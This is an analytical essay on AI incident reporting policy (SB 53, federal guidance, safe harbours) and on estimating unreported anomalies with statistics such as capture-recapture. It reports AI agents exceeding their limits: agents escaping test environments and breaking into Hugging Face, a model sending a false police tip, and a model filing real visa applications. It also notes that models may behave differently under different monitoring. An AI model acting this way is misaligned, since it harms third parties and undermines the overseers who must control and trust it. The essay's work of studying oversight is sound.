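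California might also hear about such events through another SB 53 requirement. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only to risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to assess less or to do it badly. The Coors brewery faced a similar disincentive when Colorado fined it over excess emissions that it had discovered and disclosed itself.

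### When a report amounts to a confession

A Californian report must explain why the incident qualifies, so a company reporting a deceptive model has to put in writing that the event showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The form has no place to report something odd that nobody understands yet. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, since governments want reports partly to find out whether an event was dangerous.

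Reporting carries more stigma when reports are rare. If a state receives one report every two years, and every reportable event involves a death, an injury or a step towards catastrophe, the mere fact that a company has filed one is alarming, whereas one more report hardly attracts attention where companies file hundreds a year. A high threshold therefore makes reporting more damaging for a company when an event clearly exceeds it. When an event is near the threshold, the company risks little by keeping quiet, because it can say in good faith that it thought the event fell short.

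California's 15-day reporting deadline gives companies a reason to delay deciding whether an event is a critical safety incident. The 15 days run from the discovery of such an incident, so a company that has not yet concluded that an event qualifies can argue that they have not begun. Under a similar rule, General Motors employees avoided the word "defect".

A deadline that runs from discovery also doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened the delay by a few days at most,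 but regular searches of the logs might have shortened it by weeks.

Lowering the threshold would also give the state more reports to read, and the extra work depends on how many events companies must report. Suppose six developers each had to report 30 forbidden accesses a month, the figure from the earlier triage example. The state would receive 2,160 reports a year. At two hours each, reading them would occupy two or three officials, which California can afford. If automatic monitors instead flagged 30 events a day at each company, the state would receive about 65,700 reports a year and need some 77 officials to read them. A report of another incident like the Hugging Face one could then easily go unread for weeks.

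### Narrow duties or wide ones

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to avoid such a flood by keeping mandatory reporting narrow. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that the law define reportable incidents precisely and tie them to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. Companies would share anomalies and near misses voluntarily. The forum warns that if telling a competitor about a problem can trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will tell their competitors less. It also says that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because nobody has had time to find the cause.

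These are sensible points, but they come from an organisation whose members would have to do the reporting. Those members have an interest in having few duties and in deciding for themselves what to share. The forum also wants reporting companies to help write the definitions. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 had already become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

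In March 2025, the forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats from outsiders, and dangerous capabilities, including model autonomy. The forum calls the first year's results promising and says they led to concrete security improvements, but it does not describe any. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how companies used the agreement were unclear.

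The agreement faced a harder test in the summer of 2026 and does not seem to have done well. Agents had been getting out of test environments at several member companies, yet Anthropic searched its own transcripts only after OpenAI's public disclosure, 16 months after the agreement began. A company cannot share what it has not noticed, but OpenAI's disclosure did more to make other companies look for incidents than the private channel had.

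Arnold and Llerena would make the reporting duty cover more events but easier to meet. Companies would report whatever is most likely to change a government's or the public's view of the risks: unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which companies might anonymise and aggregate. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account later.

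They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and wrote for policymakers. Researchers like them would benefit from more information and would not have to produce it. They defend a wide reporting duty on the ground that each report would take little work, but they also want agencies to have powers to investigate and demand details. A company deciding whether to send a two-line notice will think about the investigation that might follow. "Unexpected" is also a loose standard, since people come to expect whatever happens often.

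Aggregation would make the volume of reports much more manageable. If each of the six developers sent a monthly table of its forbidden accesses, the state would have 72 tables to read a year instead of 2,160 reports, and could see whether the rate was rising. But a table would hide any pattern that appears only when someone reads the cases. Anonymity also offers limited protection when there are so few frontier developers. If a report had said that an unnamed company's agents had attacked a major host of AI models, people would soon have worked out that the company was OpenAI.

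The two proposals are partly compatible. A legislature could require quick individual reports whenever an agent gets into someone else's system, whether or not it does damage, and only counts for lesser anomalies. That would have covered the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to decide whether an agent had been deceptive. On balance, Arnold and Llerena's argument is stronger for breaches of other people's systems, and the forum's is stronger for the thousands of small anomalies inside a company, where mandatory individual reports would mostly produce paperwork.

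### Did OpenAI suffer for disclosing?

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena is an order to hand over information. It is not itself a penalty, but it takes lawyers' time and may lead to a penalty later. California had decided that its reporting law did not apply to the breach, but its attorney general then used a different power to demand information from the company that had disclosed it. Another company's lawyer could reasonably conclude that voluntary disclosure brings a legal demand that the company could avoid by lawfully staying silent.

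That conclusion may be too strong. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and told the FBI, so OpenAI's part in it would probably have come out even if OpenAI had said nothing, and the attorney general might then have sent a harsher demand. To separate punishment for the breach from punishment for disclosing it, one would need to compare OpenAI with a company that had similar incidents and stayed silent, but outsiders wouldn't know which company that is.

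The subpoena also partly makes up for the weakness of SB 53. If the law had required a detailed report, the attorney general might not have needed the subpoena. Arnold and Llerena expect that while detail remains voluntary, companies that provide it will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Requiring detailed reports would reduce this unfairness, because forthcoming companies would no longer stand out.

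This may help explain why OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". A company that has just made an embarrassing disclosure benefits if its competitors have to make similar disclosures. OpenAI may also have changed its mind about the danger.

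### Which employees the laws protect

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop "covered employees" from disclosing certain dangers, and from retaliating against those who do, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The term covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

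The engineer who found the stray connection in her log probably meets neither condition. Her job is testing agents, which might not count as managing catastrophic risk, and an agent that listed some files on a colleague's server has not endangered the public. If her manager marks her down for reporting it, SB 53 is unlikely to protect her.

This part of the law also protects covered employees only when they speak to the attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so whatever the truth about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, it would not have protected conversations with METR as such.

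The act's most useful provision for everyday reporting, though a less well-known one, requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and to send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Employees have more reason to report when they are entitled to an answer, as workers were in the zero-defects programmes of 1965. But this channel, too, is only for catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act. California could extend it to any unexplained behaviour by an agent without changing the rest of the law.

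Illinois will also require confidential channels and protect employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

### Protecting reports without abandoning victims

Hoefer warns that a candid report can be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Such a report may describe what failed, what engineers knew and when. California keeps these reports from the public but does not stop a court or regulator from using them against the company.

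Several proposals would add legal protection, usually called a safe harbour. GovAI wants governments to run pilot schemes to encourage early, candid reporting. An earlier proposal from the policy institute IAPS, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Victims would lose more of their ability to seek compensation if this protection covered the incident as well as the report.

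Suppose a breach does $2 million of damage. The victim has a 40% chance of winning that sum in court without the developer's report, and a 90% chance with it. A report that can be used in court therefore costs the developer an extra $1 million on average. If the developer would have kept quiet to avoid that cost, barring the report from court takes nothing from the victim, who would have had no report to use. If the developer would have reported anyway, barring the report costs the victim $1 million on average. Immunity for the incident itself is worse for the victim, because it removes even the 40% chance.

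This suggests protecting voluntary reports more than compulsory ones, and protecting the document but not the facts in it. Hugging Face could still sue using its own logs and those it obtained from OpenAI, but only if the logs still exist, and some companies delete them after 30 days. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep. A safe harbour without such a rule could leave a victim without evidence.

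Any rule that keeps incident reports confidential should also require the developer to tell those affected. A confidential report to a state agency would not have alerted the organisations that Anthropic's models got into.

Reports of near misses are the easiest to protect because nobody has a claim yet, though somebody may have one later. If a company reports ten harmless escapes and the eleventh does serious damage, the first ten reports are the best evidence that it knew about the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to bar those reports as proof that the ten events broke a rule, but allow them as proof that the company did nothing afterwards. This would make reports slightly riskier to write, mainly for companies that do not intend to fix the problems they report.

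### Confidential channels for near misses

In October 2026 the federal government published voluntary guidance that comes much closer to the engineer's case than any of the state laws. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, and the incident need not affect any outsider. One example is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a human introduced. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

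Hoefer gives another case from Anthropic. A model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form could not load it, so it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them. The different rules would apply to these cases roughly as follows.

| Event | State definition | EU duty | Federal guidance |
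|---|---|---|---|
| An agent lists files on a colleague's server | Not reportable | Not reportable | A control incident if "significant", otherwise perhaps a near miss |
| A model files 20 visa applications | Almost certainly not reportable | Probably not reportable | A control incident |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to California | OpenAI notified the authorities | A control incident |

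The guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, so companies will have to determine whether that happened before they can classify an event. This could take a while, as the dispute over Microsoft's Copilot showed.

Whether companies use the channels will depend on what else the government does with the information. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems run by regulators from those run by agencies without regulatory power, and NASA's success with pilots supports the second kind. NIST, which writes standards, might qualify as such an agency. But Hoefer reports that the White House's new AI task force also announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and gave the job of designing the process to Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War. A company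 that hopes to sell to the military may not want to tell it about near misses.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about a federal bill from July called FRONTIER, describes plans for incident reporting, independent audits, an emergency power and limits on state law in three areas. SB 53 already lets California's emergency office designate federal rules or guidance that are at least about as strict as its own, which developers may then choose to follow instead. A developer that makes this choice and falls short breaks California law. If the October guidance qualified, it would therefore change from a voluntary document to a binding one for any company that opted in.

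The state and federal plans both focus on developers of the most advanced models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this focus is too narrow. They cite a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier developers might not see such an attack. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its emergency office must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's is optional.

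Newsom began revising California's approach in September with an order that CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training and use. They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and limit AI that designs its own successors. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

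The shutdown power may be a good idea, but it means that a company reporting an escape would risk losing the use of its best model as well as bad publicity. That risk is hard to avoid in clear emergencies. For near misses, the legislature could reduce companies' fear of reporting by sending reports to an office with no say over shutdowns. That office would alert the emergency office only when an event met criteria published in advance.

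That office would have to do its own triage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. A state that collected near-miss reports without reading them would learn no more from them than OpenAI did from its June alert.

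## How can anyone tell whether a low count means few problems or few reports?

Nobody can tell from the count alone. A developer needs a second way of detecting the same events to see what share of them its staff report.

### What goes into a count

The earlier formula for recorded anomalies, *r* × *n*, took the number that staff notice, *n*, as given. But *n* depends on how many events occur, *N*, and on the share of them that anyone notices, *d*:

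reported count = *N* × *d* × *r*

Three departments could each report 40 forbidden accesses in a quarter for very different reasons:

| Department | Events (*N*) | Share noticed (*d*) | Share of those reported (*r*) | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100% | 80% | 40 |
| B | 200 | 50% | 40% | 40 |
| C | 800 | 50% | 10% | 40 |

Department C has 16 times as many events as department A and hears about one in 20 of them.

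People tend to forget *d*. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many AI failures look so much like ordinary work that organisations get used to them before anyone sees a hazard. They offer no new data, but the engineer's stray connection fits their argument because it happened in a run that finished its task.

### When the search improves

The number of new publicly known software vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can use, more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. Each one gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* counts 48,196 new CVEs in 2025. For 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 93,450 by 9 November, and Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported a total above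 100,000 on 18 November. In July, forecasters had still expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) traces most of the new entries to old code in widely used products, which AI models have searched much more thoroughly since April. Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June and 1,415 in October. A flaw in code written 20 years ago already existed in 2025, so for these flaws *N* stayed the same and *d* rose.

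Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better searching, but also to two organisations filling in old records they had never catalogued, which raises *r*, and to growth in the amount of software, which raises *N*.

The danger does not seem to have grown as fast as the list, which has about doubled. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that new CVEs rose 45% in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose only 10%, to 495, or 1.4% of new CVEs. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026), and 2.7% in late 2023.

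That percentage has two problems. Garrity warns that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the recent figures may rise. More organisations can also now issue CVE numbers, which inflates only the denominator, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other. Counting only the flaws that attackers use within a fixed period after publication avoids both problems. Garrity counted about 200 used within 31 days, almost the same as the 194 in the 2025 figures and the 196 in the 2024 figures.

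Google, however, found that exploitation also grew by almost 100%, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is looking and what they include, so both companies may be right about their own data. Better searching still explains most of the doubling in CVEs, but the danger may also have grown.

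The same effect distorts comparisons between products. *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk* (Heaton, 2026) compares the Linux kernel, one of the most closely examined programs in the world, with FortiOS, which runs Fortinet's firewalls. Attackers have used 33 of the kernel's 15,006 recorded vulnerabilities and 24 of FortiOS's 284. Scrutiny explains only part of this difference, because many kernel flaws are useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine.

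An AI developer that installs a better monitor in March should therefore expect its incident count to jump in April. Under a zero-incidents target, the manager who paid for the monitor would appear to have caused the incidents. The developer can check whether incidents really increased by running the new monitor on old logs, if it has kept them. Suppose the old monitor flagged 40 events in February and the new one flags 80 in April. If the new monitor finds 78 in the February logs, the change of monitor explains nearly all of the increase.

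### What a zero can prove

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent runs and nobody records a forbidden access. If the true rate is *p* per run and somebody records every event, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)^1000

If an event happens in about 0.3% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is about 5%. When 1,000 runs produce no events, statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper limit on the rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. For any large number of runs with no events, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the approximate limit.

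If staff would have noticed and reported only one event in five, recorded events occur at a fifth of the true rate. The same zero is then compatible with a true rate five times as high:

| Share of events noticed and reported | 95% upper limit after 1,000 clean runs | Events per month at that limit, with 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 150 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 300 |
| 20% | 1.5% | 750 |
| 5% | 6% | 3,000 |
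| 0% | none | any number |

Even the top row is weaker than it sounds. The agents in the earlier triage example touched a forbidden resource 6 times in 10,000 runs, which is often enough to need investigating. At that rate, there is still a 55% chance that they would not touch it at all in 1,000 runs.

The runs must also be independent. If they come in batches of five, as in the earlier example, and every run in a batch has the same outcome, the company has only 200 independent observations, and the limit is 1.5% even with perfect reporting. A clean test result also applies only to similar conditions, since Kasneci and Kasneci caution that a model that complies under one form of oversight may not comply with different tools or monitoring.

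A record can show no problems even when problems exist. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In early December 2026, it listed none in OpenEMR, a medical records program. But Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reported that attackers had used eight OpenEMR vulnerabilities against VulnCheck's decoys, which are deliberately vulnerable machines that record attacks.

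The upper limit depends on the share of problems that get reported, which can't be worked out from a count of zero. A target of zero probably lowers that share, so a clean record is weaker evidence of few problems when the team was under pressure to produce one.

### Estimating what nobody saw

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching another batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for anomalies when a company has two separate ways of finding them.

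Suppose automated monitors flag 60 forbidden accesses in a quarter, staff report 40, and 12 appear in both sets. Staff reported 12 of the 60 that the monitors flagged, or 20%. If they also reported 20% of everything else, their 40 reports imply a total of 200:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The company saw 88 of these (60 + 40 − 12), so both routes missed about 112. The estimate is rough because the overlap could by chance have been 8 or 16, which would have given totals of 300 or 150.

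The 20% depends on both how often staff notice a problem and how often they report one they've noticed. To separate the two, the company can check who opened the logs of the 60 flagged runs. If staff opened 40 of those logs and reported 12 events, they looked at 67% of the runs and reported 30% of those. They may have missed the problem in some of the logs they opened, so the share of noticed problems they reported is probably higher than 30%.

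The method assumes that an event which one route catches is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. That is often false, because monitors and people both find the obvious events. Suppose 20 events in the quarter were obvious, such as an agent crashing a server, and 420 were subtle:

| | Events | Flagged by monitors | Reported by staff | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
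| Subtle | 420 | 45 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 40 and 12 as before, so the company would again estimate 200 events when there were 440. The obvious events produce most of the overlap and make both routes look better than they are. Calculating each row separately gives the right answer here (15 × 12 / 9 = 20 and 45 × 28 / 3 = 420), but the company has to sort the events well, and an overlap of three is very weak evidence.

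Other mistakes push the estimate up. If staff don't report an event because a monitor has already flagged it, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total is too large. The same happens if a triager doesn't recognise that a flag and a report describe one event. Missing half of the 12 matches would double the estimate to 400. False alarms also inflate it, so somebody should remove them first.

VulnCheck's decoys allow this kind of comparison, with almost the same numbers. Garrity reports that in the first half of 2026 the decoys recorded attacks using 61 newly exploited flaws, and that CISA's catalogue listed 12 of them (20%). Decoys mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet, so the share of flaws CISA lists may be quite different for targeted attacks. VulnCheck's own list can't be checked this way, because VulnCheck automatically adds every exploited flaw its decoys record.

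Duplicate findings are another kind of overlap. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in other people's software. VulnCheck noted that the ledger's duplicates, flaws somebody else had also found, rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. That is about 4% of the ledger's 37,966 findings. Such a small share might suggest that a very large number of flaws remain unfound, but most of the findings were not yet public, and more duplicates may turn up as maintainers work through them.

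### Signs that reports are missing

Companies without a second route have to rely on indirect signs. Each of these has an innocent explanation that somebody should check before accusing a team of hiding anything:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident with no recorded near misses before it | It was the first of its kind, perhaps because a new model behaves differently | Search old logs for the same behaviour |
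| Reports fall before a release or bonus date | The team runs fewer tests while it prepares the release | Compare reports with monitor flags from the same weeks |
| Outsiders reveal problems first | The only traces were on the outsiders' machines | Look for earlier signs in the company's own logs |
| A team uses agents heavily and reports nothing | Its agents do simple work with few permissions, or it was lucky | Compare it with teams doing similar work |

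A lack of near-miss reports at an AI developer is like the lack of minor-injury reports at Network Rail. It is most suspicious when a log search finds several earlier cases that people had opened but not reported.

The share of flagged events that staff report can help explain the drop in reports before a release. Suppose staff normally report 20% of the events that monitors flag, but report only one of 30 in the last fortnight before a release. If the reporting rate had not changed, staff would report one or none of the 30 only about 1% of the time. A quieter testing schedule could explain fewer flags, but not the smaller share reported. Staff may just have been too busy to file reports, which is less worrying than deliberate silence but leaves the company equally uninformed.

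A team may report no events simply by chance. If staff across the company report two events per 10,000 runs, a team with 20,000 runs should report about four, but it would report none about 2% of the time. In a company with 50 such teams, at least one will probably report none by chance.

Discovery by outsiders is the most ambiguous sign, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer concealed a problem or ranked it too low. Hugging Face found the break-in first, although OpenAI's staff had already investigated some of the earlier activity.

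None of these signs should become a score, because a manager who knows that auditors look for an absence of near-miss reports can tell the team to file a few.

### A fair comparison of the two regimes

A developer could test the central claim on its own teams, but it would have to vary the wording and the penalty separately. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use a form headed "anomaly" that asks for cost and frequency, and the rest would use one headed "failure". A separate random draw would decide which teams' performance reviews include the incident count. The developer could then compare the four groups to see whether the wording has any effect when the penalty stays the same.

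The trial should randomise whole teams, or all the teams under one manager, since colleagues talk and a manager can't easily apply two sets of rules at once. Deliberately introducing a penalty that may suppress safety reports is hard to defend. A company that already has a zero-incidents target can avoid doing so by dropping the target in randomly chosen teams first and in the rest a year later. In every group, severe events should go straight to senior staff, with no penalty for the reporter, so the results may not apply to these events, where people have the most to lose.

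The share of known events that staff report would be a better outcome to measure than the raw number of reports. Monitors can supply some of these known events if their flags go to a separate group first, so that staff don't copy them. The developer can also plant a known number of harmless test events in the logs. Staff should know that the developer plants these events, but not when.

Engineers who expect planted events could dismiss a real one, much as OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed the June alert. Engineers should have to treat every event as real until the person running the experiment confirms that it was planted.

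The developer should measure a second outcome, the number of real events per 10,000 runs, since supporters of zero defects are right that a penalty may make people more careful. Every team needs the same monitors for that comparison. The developer should also record how quickly the teams repair faults, how often the same fault returns and how much time the reports take. The people who rate the severity of events shouldn't know which group a team is in. The developer should also give staff a short survey on what they think will happen to them if they report, because a team that doesn't believe the penalty has gone can't show the effect of removing it.

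The experiment should last about a year after two months of baseline measurements, so that it covers an annual review and several releases. It also needs many teams. Suppose staff report 20% of planted events under one rule and 40% under the other. With 20 planted events per team, about 40 teams would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if lasting differences between teams account for a fifth of the variation in reporting. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 140 teams. Few developers have that many comparable teams, so several might have to pool their results. Serious accidents would still be too rare to show which rule is safer.

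### What outsiders can see

AI developers mostly publish accounts of particular incidents, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic and OpenAI have released high-level, anonymised usage data, but disclosure is limited overall. Outsiders can't turn a number of incidents into a rate without knowing how often people use a system and for what. Anthropic did better when it disclosed how many transcripts it had searched, although outsiders don't know how many cases such a search would miss.

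Public databases fill some of the gap. The OECD's incident monitor scans reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. An event usually reaches them only after someone outside the company notices it and a journalist or volunteer writes it up, so they rarely include near misses inside a company or small harms spread over many people. If newspapers covered AI less for a year, that year would look safer in the record. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which is sensible but makes the count depend partly on how keen the volunteers are.

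Sean McGregor, who founded that database, hoped companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, concedes that after eight years this has not happened as planned. He thinks fear of lawsuits keeps companies from writing down harms. Many instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but sound less incriminating.

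This modestly supports neutral vocabulary, since it suggests that companies afraid to record something under one name will record it under another. But the fear McGregor describes is of lawsuits, and it affects the company's lawyers more than the engineer reading her log. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could get faults fixed, but it wouldn't help outsiders count incidents.

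Outsiders could make the capture-recapture estimate themselves if developers published four numbers each quarter for each kind of event: how many times agents ran, how many events monitors flagged, how many events staff reported, and how many events were both flagged and reported. These numbers would not identify any employee or reveal how the monitors work. A company could still inflate the overlap by telling staff to report everything the monitors had already flagged, so an auditor would need to check whether the flag or the report came first.
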